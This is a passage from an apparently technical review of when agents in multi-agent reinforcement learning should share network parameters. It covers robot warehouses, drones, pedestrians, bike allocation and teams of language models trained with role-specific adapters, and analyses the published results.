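| Warehouse, 4 robots | 2.93 ± 2.25 | 7.03 ± 3.72 | 0.57 ± 0.28 | 2.42 ± 3.52 |
| Warehouse, 16 robots | 0.33 ± 0.15 | 32.27 ± 3.16 | 1.03 ± 0.64 | 21.30 ± 15.13 |
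| Foraging | 0.91 ± 0.05 | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.83 ± 0.02 | 0.91 ± 0.05 |
| StarCraft, MMM2 | 72 ± 15 | 179 ± 7 | 129 ± 18 | 168 ± 30 |

The differences are most striking in the 16-robot warehouse. Returns are totals for the whole team, so SePS's 32.27 is roughly two deliveries per robot in an episode, while 0.33 is one delivery by the whole fleet every three episodes. The score of 1.03 for full sharing without labels is weak evidence about pooling experience, because those robots had no way to know which colour of shelf to deliver. It is fairer to compare SePS with the labelled network, which scored 21.30. The labelled network's runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15.13, so its main weakness may be unreliability.

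In the landmark task with three colours, separate networks did almost as well as SePS, and the difference was well within the spread between runs. But with 30 agents, SePS took little more than half as long to train as separate networks, and with 200 agents Christianos and colleagues found separate networks infeasible to train.

The labelled network did worse when the colours had unequal numbers of agents. It scored −547 with five colours of six agents each, but −722 when the colours had 2, 2, 2, 15 and 9 agents. SePS scored −372 and −379 on the same two tasks. The labelled network's lower score fits the earlier argument that the more numerous agents dominate the updates to a shared network.

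In StarCraft, even full sharing without labels beat separate networks. Christianos and colleagues suggest that the units need to act alike, for example by attacking the same enemy, and that sharing somehow helps them learn from a common reward. The difference between SePS and the labelled network is too small, given the spread, to show which is better. Each score is the highest return a method reached in evaluation, which favours methods whose performance fluctuates during training.

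### Why sparse rewards favour pooling

Separate networks nearly matched SePS in the landmark task but failed in the larger warehouses. Christianos and colleagues attribute the failure to the sparse reward. A robot that moves at random almost never delivers the right shelf, and its network has nothing to learn from until it does. When robots share a network, that network can learn from the rare successes of all of them.

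A simple calculation gives an idea of how large this effect can be. Suppose each robot has a probability $p$ of making a delivery by luck in any episode, independently of the others. A network that controls one robot waits $1/p$ episodes on average for its first reward, and a network that controls eight waits about $1/(8p)$. Every network has to get a first reward before the whole team can learn, so the slowest one matters most. For sixteen separate networks, the average wait for the slowest is about

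$$\frac{1}{p}\left(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1{16}\right) \approx \frac{3.4}{p}$$

For two groups of eight, it is

$$\frac{1}{8p}\left(1 + \frac12\right) \approx \frac{0.19}{p}$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, the separate networks need about 3,400 episodes and the groups about 190.

One success is also rarely enough. A2C uses each sample for only one update, and its small bonus for unpredictable behaviour pushes the policy back towards random until the next success. Eight robots succeed eight times as often, so what the policy learns from one success is more likely to last until the next.

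With a dense reward, a separate network learns something from nearly every step, and pooling the agents' experience mainly reduces noise. A designer can therefore get some idea of how much sharing will help by running the untrained team and counting how often each agent earns any reward.

### A wider network did not help

Christianos and colleagues also tested whether the labelled network was too small to handle more colours. With ten agents and the usual two layers of 128 units, performance had already dropped sharply at three colours. They then widened the layers as they added colours, up to 401 units each for eight colours. The network still failed to learn the tasks, even though it had at least as many parameters as eight separate networks.

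Christianos and colleagues therefore blame interference. Extra parameters also failed to help the shared policy in *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?*, and could even hurt it, but the main problem there was dilution. Because Christianos and colleagues didn't measure the gradients, their test can't show whether the updates opposed or diluted each other. This matters because longer training can make up for dilution but may not overcome opposing updates. A wider network may also need a different learning rate, and they don't mention retuning it.

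The 2026 paper has a more useful result for choosing groups. Separate policies clearly outperformed shared ones when two neighbouring phases of its task needed different policies, but the two approaches performed about equally when the phases had the same best policy.

### Pedestrians walking in opposite directions

Komatsu (2023) compared sharing within groups to sharing across them in a simulated corridor where half the pedestrians walk right and half walk left. The corridor is 8 cells wide and 20 long, and a pedestrian who leaves at one end comes back in at the other. Each pedestrian earns 1 for a step in its own direction and −1 for a step in the opposite direction. It observes the 11 × 11 cells around it but can't tell which way the others are heading.

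The pedestrians use echo-state networks, in which the internal connections are random and fixed and only the output layer is trained, by least squares on the pooled experience. In the main experiment, each direction has its own output layer, which is trained independently.

With 32 or 48 pedestrians, sharing one policy within each direction worked well, and each direction formed its own lanes. Training every pedestrian individually performed the same or slightly worse. Using a single network for both directions, with a tag for the pedestrian's group, kept the average score about the same or raised it slightly, but lowered the worst pedestrian's score.

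With 64 pedestrians, who fill 40% of the corridor, the two separately trained groups walked into each other and jammed in every trial. The individual learners didn't form lanes either, but the single network with a tag did in some trials. Komatsu offers two explanations and can't distinguish between them. Pooling may have helped both groups learn that they need different lanes, or the tag may have confused some pedestrians, whose erratic steps loosened the jam.

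The left-walkers and right-walkers may be one type, in which case this result doesn't show that sharing across types works better. Wang and Lawry's test for types allows relabelling, and rotating the corridor by 180° turns every left-walker into a right-walker. If a designer rotated the left-walkers' observations and actions in the same way, all 64 pedestrians could share a network without a tag, and one rule, "keep to your right", would produce lanes for both directions. Komatsu's separate groups may therefore have done badly because they split one type in half.

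### Eighteen drones after a disaster

Xu, Zha and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable UAV Multi-Hop Networking via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, also divided physically identical agents into groups, but found that it was better not to share a policy at all. In their simulation, eighteen drones restore mobile coverage to about 150 users in a 3.5 by 3.5 kilometre square with base stations at three corners. A drone can serve users only if it can reach a base station directly or through other drones.

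Xu and colleagues sorted the drones into four groups by their starting distance from the nearest base station. All drones receive a team reward, with extra rewards for serving users and for relaying other drones' traffic. The weights of these extra rewards differ between groups, so some groups concentrate on relaying and others on serving users. Each drone normally has its own network. In a separate experiment, they let more and more drones within each group share networks, which reduced the number of networks from 18 to 4.

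| | 4 networks | 18 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Users connected | 45% | 65% |
| Average data rate | 5.1 Mbps | 7.4 Mbps |
| Training time | 20 hours | 40 hours |

Performance rose steadily between these extremes, with three runs for each setting. Xu and colleagues conclude that sharing made the drones' strategies too similar.

The long training probably explains much of the result. It lasted 25,000 episodes of 400 steps, so even a network that controlled one drone received ten million samples. After that many, extra samples from other drones add little, but drones that share a network must still use the same policy. Each version also trained for the same number of episodes, so the separate networks used twice as many hours of computing. A designer with only 20 hours would need to know how the 18 networks performed halfway through training.

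Starting distance is a crude basis for groups because the drones and the users move. A drone that begins near a base station may be more useful elsewhere later. The drones also had no identity labels. Each received its own position and link strengths, plus information about the whole network. Labels might have let drones in the same group take different roles without separate neural networks.

### Measuring how different two agents are

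The pedestrian and drone examples both show that the choice of groups can matter as much as the choice to share a policy. Hu and colleagues try to replace the designer's judgement about groups with a measurement of how agents differ. They call these differences heterogeneity, and the table defines the five kinds exactly. Agents also count as different if the relevant sets of states, observations or actions differ.

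| Kind of heterogeneity | Two agents differ if | Example with two carts |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | the same global state can give them different observations | One camera covers a wider angle |
| Response transition | the same state and joint action can move them to different states of their own | One cart accelerates more slowly |
| Effect transition | the same state and action of their own can change the rest of the environment differently | One cart pushes boxes aside |
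| Objective | the same state and joint action can earn them different rewards | Only one cart earns rewards for red shelves |
| Policy | the same observation can lead to different action probabilities | One cart always goes first |

To measure the size of a difference, let $F_i(\cdot \mid x)$ be the distribution of outcomes for agent $i$ in situation $x$. For objective heterogeneity, for example, $x$ is the state and joint action, and the outcome is the reward. The distance between agents $i$ and $j$ is

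$$d_{ij}^F = \int D\big[F_i(\cdot \mid x),\, F_j(\cdot \mid x)\big]\; p(x)\, dx$$

where $p(x)$ is how often situation $x$ occurs and $D$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to be shifted to match another.

Suppose a new cart moves 1 metre when it drives forward and a worn cart moves 0.8 metres. Then $D$ is 0.2 metres for driving forward. If the carts are otherwise identical and drive forward in 30% of the samples, their distance is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 metres. If they rarely drove forward during training, the same wear would add little to the distance. The distance therefore depends on how the agents behave during training as well as how they are built.

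In most environments nobody can write down $F_i$, so Hu and colleagues learn it from samples. They use an encoder and decoder much like those in SePS, except that the encoder receives the situation as well as the agent's number. They then compute the distance from the agents' codes instead of from metres or rewards.

Grouping combines the four kinds that come from the environment. The decoder predicts an agent's next state, next observation and reward from its current state and action. The reward is one number and the observation may be a hundred, so the reward is repeated many times in the data to give it enough weight when the networks are trained.

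In the test scenario, this combined distance was similar whether the agents fully shared a network or had separate ones. It also separated the groups sooner than a distance based on policies did. This matters because agents that share a network without labels have identical policies by construction, so a method that splits groups only when policies differ would never split them.

### Regrouping during training

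HetDPS, the sharing method that Hu and colleagues built on this distance, updates the groups during training:

1. The agents train as usual for a fixed number of updates.
2. The program computes the distance between every pair of agents.
3. A clustering method called affinity propagation forms new groups and chooses how many there should be.
4. The program matches each new group to the old group with which it has most members in common, as far as possible, and the new group inherits that group's network.
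5. If there are more groups than before, the program copies networks for the extra ones. If there are fewer, it merges networks, for example by averaging their parameters.

Hu and colleagues tested HetDPS and seven alternatives on four coloured-landmark tasks and eight StarCraft maps. They combined each method with MAPPO, which uses a centralised critic, so the groups did not train independently. HetDPS was the best method or comparable to the best on every task and map. It used one set of hyperparameters throughout, while several of the alternatives needed tuning for each task.

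The measurements slow training down. HetDPS ran at 0.712 times the speed of full sharing, so a run that takes ten hours with full sharing takes about fourteen. SePS, which groups agents only once, ran at 0.986 times the speed. Separate networks ran at 0.952 times the speed, so HetDPS was slower than not sharing at all. The time savings that Christianos et al. and Xu et al. found were almost absent here, which suggests they depend heavily on the number of agents and on the software. HetDPS also has to compare every pair of agents, which means 105 pairs for the fifteen warehouse machines but 499,500 for a thousand agents.

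There is little reason to regroup repeatedly in the landmark tasks. With 15 agents and three colours, the average reward was −10.12 when HetDPS regrouped every 20 updates and −9.87 when it regrouped every 2,000. Hu and colleagues rightly present this as robustness to how often HetDPS regroups, but the agents' colours never change in these tasks, so a correct grouping at the start would remain correct.

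On the easier StarCraft maps, the distances often didn't match the unit types, and on one of them the Marines, Marauders and Medivac tended towards similar policies. On harder versions with the same units, the distances did match the types. On maps with only one type of unit, differences appeared between identical units, which Hu and colleagues interpret as a division of roles. So the groups HetDPS forms can be larger or smaller than the nominal types.

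This is consistent with Wang and Lawry's definition because their types don't depend on the agents' policies or starting positions, whereas Hu and colleagues' distance uses only situations that occur in training. That distance can therefore be large between two identical Marines who start in different places. SePS had a similar problem on MMM2, where units of the same type had different codes because of their starting positions, although K-means still grouped them by type.

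It is less clear whether the unusual groups caused the good results. A direct test would compare HetDPS with a version that keeps agents grouped by unit type and is otherwise unchanged. The closest comparison in the experiments is with SePS, but it also differs from HetDPS in how it measures agents and whether it regroups them.

### Other automatic methods

*Adaptive Parameter Sharing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2023) uses the SePS clusters but keeps a single network. Its method, AdaPS, switches off a different set of neurons for each group. A small random network turns each group's average code into a number between 0 and 1 for every neuron, and the group uses only the neurons whose number exceeds 0.2. Neurons that several groups use learn from all of those groups. For 30 agents in three groups, AdaPS trains as many parameters as full sharing and a third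 as many as SePS.

Another method, DyPS, repeats the clustering periodically during training and gives each group its own network. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Mobility Resource Allocation with Hierarchical Adaptive Grouping* (Nooshi and He, 2025) goes further with HAG-PS, which splits a group when its members' recent behaviour becomes too varied and merges two groups when they become similar. Small groups have their own output layers, larger groups share the earlier layers, and every agent has a short list of learned numbers as its label.

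They tested it on the problem of moving shared bikes between 106 districts of Manhattan, using 1.2 million real trips from January 2024. The score is the percentage of requests for a bike that the system can meet:

| Method | Requests met |
|---|---|
| Full sharing | 43.84% |
| No sharing | 51.18% |
| SePS, grouped once | 64.77% |
| DyPS, regrouped periodically | 69.09% |
| HAG-PS | 77.21% |

Full sharing came last, and every kind of grouping beat separate networks. Regrouping seems to account for only a modest part of the gains. DyPS beat SePS by about four points, and HAG-PS still reached 75.10% when Nooshi and He turned off splitting and merging. They call the results preliminary and give a single figure per method, with no measure of variation between runs.

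### Why the rankings disagree

Li and colleagues repeated experiments in three of the environments used to test SePS, and the methods ranked differently. In the warehouse, separate networks, which had failed almost completely in the earlier tests, performed about as well as SePS. In foraging, where SePS had come first in 2021, it learned inefficiently and did worse than AdaPS. Kim and colleagues also found that SePS lagged in foraging and in a newer version of StarCraft.

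Li and colleagues attribute the lost performance to smaller batches, since dividing agents into $K$ groups leaves each network with only $1/K$ of the samples. Kim and colleagues attribute it to the clustering, which relies on early data that may not represent later data. More training would help with the smaller batches, but it wouldn't repair a bad grouping. Kim and colleagues also fixed the number of clusters at two or three for each set of tasks, although they found the best number varied from task to task.

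The amount of data alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose lack of data costs a policy $100/\sqrt{m}$ points, where $m$ is the number of samples that its network has received. Let eight agents share a network at a permanent cost of 1 point, because they can't specialise. After $n$ samples per agent, the losses are

$$\text{shared: } 1 + \frac{100}{\sqrt{8n}} \qquad\qquad \text{separate: } \frac{100}{\sqrt{n}}$$

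After 1,000 samples per agent, sharing loses 2.1 points and separate networks lose 3.2. After 100,000, sharing loses 1.1 and separate networks lose only 0.3. The two losses are equal at about 4,200 samples. If the permanent loss from sharing were half a point, they would be equal at about 17,000. Real learning curves are less regular, but two sound experiments on the same task can give different results simply because one stopped earlier. In foraging, for example, Christianos and colleagues think separate networks might eventually have caught up with SePS.

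Tuning can have a similar effect. Christianos and colleagues tuned their settings on one task per environment and used them on the others. Hu and colleagues ran the official versions of rival methods where possible, but a method's published settings may work best on the tasks it was developed on. Kim and colleagues handled one of these problems well by adjusting the width of each network so that all methods had the same total number of parameters.

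Other comparisons change more than which agents share a network. For example, the traffic policy of Chang and colleagues scored higher than Gigaflow, but in that evaluation Gigaflow's pedestrians followed a script instead of a learned policy.

The choice of tasks also favours grouping. Christianos and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues all use tasks with coloured landmarks, and StarCraft is almost as common. In the landmark tasks, agents of one colour need the same behaviour, agents of different colours need different behaviour, and an agent's observations don't reveal its colour. A method that works out the agents' colours has therefore solved most of the problem. Few real teams divide so neatly. The drones of Xu and colleagues, which had the same hardware but needed different positions, are probably closer to what a designer will face.

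## What teams of language models show about sharing by role

The carts' network and the drones' network both start with random parameters, whereas a team of language models usually starts as several copies of one pretrained model. The designer gives each copy a role in its prompt, such as solving a problem or checking a solution. The copies can do both jobs to some extent before any reinforcement learning, but the designer still has to decide whether to train one set of parameters for all the roles or a separate set for each.

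A role prompt is a form of agent indication. In *Visual Para-Thinker++* (2026), one model plays three roles in answering questions about images, and role markers are the only inputs that distinguish the agents. A pretrained model already responds differently to different instructions, so a role prompt works from the first training step, whereas an untrained network has to learn to respond to its label. Sparse rewards made pooled experience so valuable in the simulated warehouses, and pretraining eases that difficulty because the model can already solve some of the problems before reinforcement learning begins.

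Separate networks take much more memory here, since each model has billions of parameters. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) reduces the memory needed by freezing the model's weights and adding to each weight matrix the product of two much thinner matrices. Training changes only these thinner matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 64 has 524,288 parameters, about 3% as many. *LRAgent* (Jeon, Ha and Kim, 2026) describes one frozen model with an adapter per agent as a common way to specialise roles. All agents then share the frozen weights, so the only choice left is whether to share adapters too.

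Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no critic. GRPO samples several outputs for the same prompt, and this set of outputs, not a set of agents, is the "group". An output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the correct answers each have an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58.

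### Coders, testers and reasoners

GRPO is harder to apply to a team, because later prompts contain what other agents wrote earlier. Outputs from different episodes then respond to different prompts, so comparing their rewards is unfair. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with AT-GRPO, which samples four candidate outputs each time an agent acts, computes advantages among those four, and continues the episode with the best one. An agent's reward combines the team's result with a score for its own part. A tester, for example, scores well if a correct reference program passes its tests.

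Zhao and colleagues assign agents to models with the same kind of function as $\mu$, and compare one model for all agents with one model per agent. Each team in this comparison has one agent per role, so grouping by role is the same as not sharing. In coding, a coder works with a tester. In maths, a reasoner works with an agent that writes and runs code. These are some of the success rates, in per cent, for Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters:

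| Test | 1.7B, shared | 1.7B, per role | 8B, shared | 8B, per role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 20.9 | 24.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| APPS (coding) | 17.6 | 18.6 | 45.8 | 46.5 |
| CodeContests (coding) | 4.8 | 7.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| AIME24 (maths) | 16.7 | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| AIME25 (maths) | 16.7 | 18.3 | 35.2 | 40.0 |
| OlympiadBench (maths) | 39.6 | 35.2 | 56.8 | 56.6 |
| Path planning | 96.0 | 97.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |

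Zhao and colleagues conclude that the better choice depends on the task. Coders and testers do very different work, so each benefits from its own policy. An agent that writes code to solve a maths problem also has to reason about it, so the two maths roles overlap and each can learn from the other's experience.

The coding results fit this explanation, although the gains are small. Zhao and colleagues report an average gain of 3.05 points for the 1.7B model, but that figure matches the average over only LiveCodeBench and CodeContests. With APPS included, the average is 2.4 points.

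The maths results fit less well. The roles overlap just as much with the 8B model, yet separate policies did better on both AIME exams and tied on OlympiadBench. Each AIME exam has only 30 problems, so the shared policy's lead on AIME24 with the smaller model is one problem. The main evidence that sharing helps in maths is therefore a single 4.4-point gap on OlympiadBench.

In the path-planning task, Zhao and colleagues also swapped the 1.7B team's two trained policies, and success fell from 96% to 6%. The policies had specialised, but the task didn't require separate ones, since a shared policy also reached 96%. Training the agents together mattered far more than giving them separate policies, as agents that trained alone and then worked as a team succeeded only 16% of the time.

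### Three workflows under both schemes

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, ran a fuller comparison, which includes teams with several agents in the same role. They trained three kinds of team:

- **Voting:** three voters each solve the problem, and an aggregator selects or combines their answers.
- **Orchestration:** an orchestrator proposes a plan, three workers write solutions, and a synthesiser writes the final answer.
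- **Revision:** a generator writes a solution, and an evaluator either accepts it or sends it back with criticism. In maths, the generator has up to three attempts.

Under full sharing, every role trains the same rank-64 adapter. Under group sharing, each role trains its own adapter independently, so the three voters share one and the aggregator has another. All roles receive the same reward, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The revision team has only one agent per role, so for that team group sharing is the same as no sharing.

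The 36 runs covered every combination of three workflows, three sizes of Qwen3, two subjects and two schemes, with one random seed each. The table shows the best maths accuracy (%) within the first 300 training steps. For the last column, Zeng and colleagues trained a model alone as a solver and then used it in every role.

| Workflow | Model size | Full sharing | Group sharing | Lone solver in every role |
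|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 0.6B | 28.3 | 28.5 | 32.1 |
| Voting | 1.7B | 46.5 | 50.9 | 50.2 |
| Voting | 4B | 59.4 | 68.1 | 71.0 |
| Orchestration | 0.6B | 31.6 | 36.0 | 37.7 |
| Orchestration | 1.7B | 52.3 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| Orchestration | 4B | 69.6 | 67.9 | 76.1 |
| Revision | 0.6B | 29.5 | 39.5 | 32.8 |
| Revision | 1.7B | 50.5 | 57.6 | 48.4 |
| Revision | 4B | 65.8 | 75.2 | 71.9 |

Group sharing had the higher peak in 16 of the 18 comparisons across both subjects. In 13 of them, it led by more than two points, and Zeng and colleagues treat differences below roughly that level as ties. With one seed per run, any single gap is weak evidence, but the consistency in maths is hard to attribute to chance.

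The coding results are weaker. When Zeng and colleagues compared runs over the same number of steps, group sharing clearly led only in the revision workflow with the two smaller models. Full sharing had its largest lead with the 4B revision team, scoring 38.1% to group sharing's 30.3%. Much of that gap came about because the group-sharing run ended early, and over the same number of steps the difference was within noise.

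### Short outputs dominate a shared adapter

Full sharing learned more slowly in nearly every pair of runs, and Zeng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how the training program averages the loss. The program first averages over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each output, then over all outputs. In the 1.7B voting team under full sharing, the aggregator wrote an average of 163 tokens and a voter wrote 2,241. Each output counts equally, so each of the aggregator's tokens has about 14 times the weight of a voter's.

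Averaging over more tokens also cancels more of the gradient. If the gradients from different tokens pointed in unrelated directions, the average over $L$ tokens would have a length proportional to $1/\sqrt{L}$. With three voters for each aggregator, the aggregator's share of the two roles' gradients would be about

$$\frac{1/\sqrt{163}}{1/\sqrt{163} + \sqrt{3}/\sqrt{2241}} \approx 0.68$$

The aggregator writes only a quarter of the outputs, but Zeng and colleagues measured its actual share at several points in training and found it was between 76% and 90%. When they averaged over all tokens at once, such shares fell to about the level expected from the number of outputs, or lower. In coding, where the aggregator's outputs were nearly as long as the voters', its share was only 15% to 33%, which may be why the two schemes differed so little there.

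These shares describe the gradient over a whole training step, not the change in the parameters. The program sorts outputs by length before dividing them into mini-batches, so the aggregator's short outputs probably dominate some of the optimiser's steps and have little influence on others.

A direct test by Zeng and colleagues is more convincing. They multiplied each output's loss by the average output length for its role, relative to the overall average. The shared adapter then made 90% of its comparable gain in 136 training steps instead of 281, close to the 109 that group sharing needed. Its peak accuracy was 49.2%, within noise of group sharing's 50.9%. But the change closed only about half of the gap in the voters' own accuracy, so the voters' share of the gradient explains only part of their slow learning.

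### A role with three members drifts

In the 1.7B voting team, accuracy with group sharing peaked at 50.9% after 190 training steps and fell to 40.7% by step 300. Full sharing had reached 46.5% by step 300 and was still improving, so which scheme looks better depends on when training stops.

Each training step covers 64 problems with eight episodes each, so the aggregator produces 512 outputs and the three voters produce 1,536. The optimiser takes one step for every 512 outputs, which gives the aggregator's adapter one step and the voters' adapter three. The voters' choice of tokens became much more random, with entropy reaching about 12 times its early level by step 290. More of their answers also hit the 5,120-token limit before they were finished. The aggregator showed no such change.

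Accuracy also fell in the 4B voting team, from 68.1% to 54.9%, and in the orchestration teams of both sizes. To find the cause, Zeng and colleagues changed one or more parts of the 1.7B voting run at a time:

| Version | Peak accuracy (training step) | Change by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Group sharing, unchanged | 50.9% (190) | −10.2 points |
| Reward each voter for its own answer | 56.0% (190) | −8.3 |
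| Train only a solver, with no team | 50.2% (170) | −7.4 |
| Merge the voters' three optimiser steps into one | 60.9% (470) | −2.0 |
| Full sharing | 48.6% (400) | −0.9 |
| Full sharing, loss weighted by length | 49.2% (190) | −14.5 |

The lone solver declined too, so the drift doesn't require a team. Merging the optimiser steps gave by far the highest peak with the same samples. Zeng and colleagues say only that merging delays the decline, and they are right not to claim more, because their merged run ended after 500 optimiser steps on the voters' adapter, while the original run took 570 before accuracy began to fall.

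The number of optimiser steps can't be the whole explanation. The fully shared adapter took four optimiser steps per training step and stayed near its peak until Zeng and colleagues gave the voters' outputs more weight. In the 1.7B revision workflow, accuracy fell late in training even though each role had only one member.

### How much of this is about sharing

Most of the drift comes from optimiser settings. It arises in group sharing because roles with more members produce more data, which means more optimiser steps when the batch size is fixed. A designer can avoid this without changing which agents share an adapter. According to Zeng and colleagues, the software for another method, Dr. MAS, already avoids it by adjusting the batch size to the amount of data.

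The aggregator accounted for 78% to 88% of the total gradient even when it had its own adapter. The averaging rule makes the roles' gradients unequal, but this harms the voters only if they share parameters with the aggregator.

A third setting is how the program standardises rewards. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, show that using one average for the whole team can make some agents' gradients far too large. Suppose nine of ten attempts at a problem succeed, and a search agent acts in only two of them, one success and one failure. The overall average reward is 0.9 with a variance of 0.09, while the search agent's average is 0.5 with a variance of 0.25. The main factor in the expected size of its squared gradient is

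$$\frac{0.25 + (0.5 - 0.9)^2}{0.09} \approx 4.6$$

If the program uses the search agent's own average and variance, the factor is 1. Feng and colleagues found that this correction improved average accuracy by 5.6% in maths and 15.2% in search, across teams with shared and separate models. Zeng and colleagues standardise rewards by role under both schemes, so this problem doesn't explain their results.

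Zeng and colleagues merged the voters' optimiser steps under group sharing and weighted the loss by length under full sharing, but they didn't train a shared adapter with both corrections, which would have isolated the effect of sharing. The 50.9% and 46.5% results therefore come from two sets of default settings, and the effect of sharing itself could be larger or smaller than the gap between them, or absent.

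Separate adapters most plausibly helped in the revision workflow, where they led by 7 to 10 points in maths at every model size. The two roles learned a joint strategy in which the generator finished its first attempt mainly when the answer was likely to be right, and the evaluator sent unfinished attempts back. Late in training, the 4B generator ran out of tokens on 60% of its first attempts, but 98% of those it finished were correct. After revision, the team answered 75% of the problems correctly.

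Under full sharing, the generator learned much less of this strategy. Zeng and colleagues replaced the evaluator with a fixed rule that retries any unfinished attempt, and the separately trained generator still led by 8 to 10 points. But the evaluator also contributed 79% to 95% of the shared gradient in this workflow in the 1.7B team. Without a run that corrects for length, it's unclear whether the generator needed its own adapter or just more weight in the shared one.

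### One solver in every role

The lone solver matched or beat both trained versions of the voting and orchestration teams. This is an unusual form of full sharing, since one network plays every role but was trained in only one. In maths, the lone solver beat the network trained on all roles in eight of nine comparisons. A single adapter can therefore play several roles well, and the problem with full sharing seems to be how training combines the roles' data. The lone solver also had a clearer reward, because its score depended only on its own answer.

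A simple majority vote over three answers from the lone 1.7B solver gave 57.8% accuracy, compared with 50.9% for the voting team with group sharing. Rewarding each voter for its own answer raised that team's peak accuracy by 5.1 points, slightly more than the gap between group sharing and full sharing. A designer who can run only one more experiment might therefore gain more by changing the reward than by changing the sharing scheme.

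Only the revision team with group sharing beat the lone solver in its own workflow, at every size in maths and at the two smaller sizes in coding. Part of its advantage is that three attempts allow more tokens than one. When the lone solver could use up to 15,360 tokens in a single response, it scored 56.4% against the revision team's 57.6% with the 1.7B model, and 76.3% against 75.2% with the 4B model. The lone solver used about half as many tokens as the team.

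This result is compatible with the theory in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (Su and Wu, 2026), because the theory concerns how much data is needed to learn a given task, while the revision team gained from a strategy that a lone solver had no chance to learn. The paper proves bounds under which specialised policies need fewer samples than one policy when subtasks are independent, but lose much of that advantage when subtasks depend on each other. The revision roles depend heavily on each other, yet the revision team was the only one to beat the lone solver.

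### A searcher and a generator

*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2026) compares the schemes on a task where the roles have different rewards. A searcher looks up documents in Wikipedia, and a generator either uses them to answer a question or abstains. The searcher earns a reward if the documents contain enough information and the generator decides to answer. The generator earns a reward for a correct answer, or for abstaining when the documents are insufficient.

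With an 8B model, a shared adapter did slightly better early in training, but separate adapters then overtook it and their lead kept growing. The average final score on seven question-answering tests was 46.6% with separate adapters and 45.2% with a shared one. With an older 7B model, the averages were 39.8% and 38.5%. Separate adapters scored higher on six of the seven tests with each model.

Park and colleagues suggest that the roles first learn from each other and later interfere as they specialise. This would be expected if sharing saves data but limits final performance, as in some of the simulated teams. But the settings also differed here. The two separate adapters had rank 32 and the shared one rank 64, which keeps the total size equal but gives each role a smaller adapter. With the 8B model, the searcher's own adapter also had a fifth of the shared adapter's learning rate, which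 could explain the shared adapter's early lead. The separate adapters' final lead is harder to explain this way, although Park and colleagues tuned their learning rates for stability.

Zeng and colleagues found the opposite early in training, when group sharing was faster in nearly every pair. Sharing across groups therefore does not always help language models early on.

Partial sharing falls between using one adapter and several. *ExRole* (2026), for example, trains a single adapter but routes each role through different parts of it. Separate models also let different groups of roles use models of different sizes, as *UnityMAS-O* notes.

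Grouping by role may still be too coarse if agents with the same role have to divide the work. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained small models to play cooperative games on a grid. In one game, some agents have to clean a river so that apples will grow for others to eat. Sharing one adapter pushed the agents towards identical behaviour, even though the standard prompt gives each agent its number. When each agent had its own adapter, some became cleaners and others became eaters, although their prompts assigned no roles.

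But separate adapters didn't guarantee cooperation. Mao and Perrault found that a pair of agents in a cooking game could earn a high reward while one of them did all the work. Agents divided the work only when the task required it.

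## What happens when the other groups are learning too

In Mao and Perrault's river game, an agent gains more from cleaning when few others clean, so the best behaviour for one adapter changes as the other adapters learn. The same non-stationarity arises between carts and drones that train separately.

### One group's effective environment

The rules of the warehouse stay the same throughout training. Let $P(s' \mid s, a_C, a_D)$ be the probability that state $s$ leads to state $s'$ when the carts take the joint action $a_C$ and the drones take $a_D$. If the carts' trainer treats the drones as part of the environment, it has to average over what the drones might do. With the drones following policy $\pi_D$, the carts face the transition probabilities

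$$P_C(s' \mid s, a_C) = \sum_{a_D} \pi_D(a_D \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_C, a_D)$$

The carts' rewards average in the same way. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) applies this averaging to long-run returns, and its learners need no other information about each other.

When the drones update to a new policy $\pi_D'$, the carts' environment shifts by

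$$P_C' - P_C = \sum_{a_D} \big[\pi_D'(a_D \mid s) - \pi_D(a_D \mid s)\big]\, P(s' \mid s, a_C, a_D)$$

The shift in the probability of $s'$ is zero only if the drones' change makes no difference to the carts. The sum of the absolute shifts over all $s'$ is at most the sum of the absolute changes in the drones' action probabilities.

Suppose a drone flies low in an aisle with probability 0.2, blocking any cart that tries to enter. A cart that drives forward then gets through 80% of the time. If the drones' next updates raise the probability of flying low to 0.6, the cart gets through only 40% of the time, although neither the carts nor the building has changed.

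Each member of a group can add to the shift. If each of three drones changes its action probabilities by a total of 0.1, the carts' environment can shift by up to 0.3. The same change in each of twelve carts can shift the drones' environment by up to 1.2, out of a maximum of 2. The smaller group may therefore have a less stable environment as well as fewer samples to learn from.

The formula assumes that the drones choose their actions from the full state. If they act on partial observations or have a memory, the average must also cover what they might have observed, but it still changes whenever they learn.

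### Old data and old predictions

Suppose a cart can also take a detour worth 0.6, while entering the aisle is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. Before the drones changed, entering was worth 0.8 on average, so it was the better choice. Now it is worth 0.4, so the detour is better. But a store of 900 old attempts and 100 new ones averages 0.76, so a cart trained on those stored samples would still enter the aisle.

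Each old sample accurately records what happened, but the store contains too few blocked attempts. The trainer could correct this by weighting each sample by the new probability of the drone's action divided by the old one. Blocked attempts would get a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and successful ones 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, which brings the average back to 0.4. But the carts' operator would need to know what each drone did and how likely that action was under both policies.

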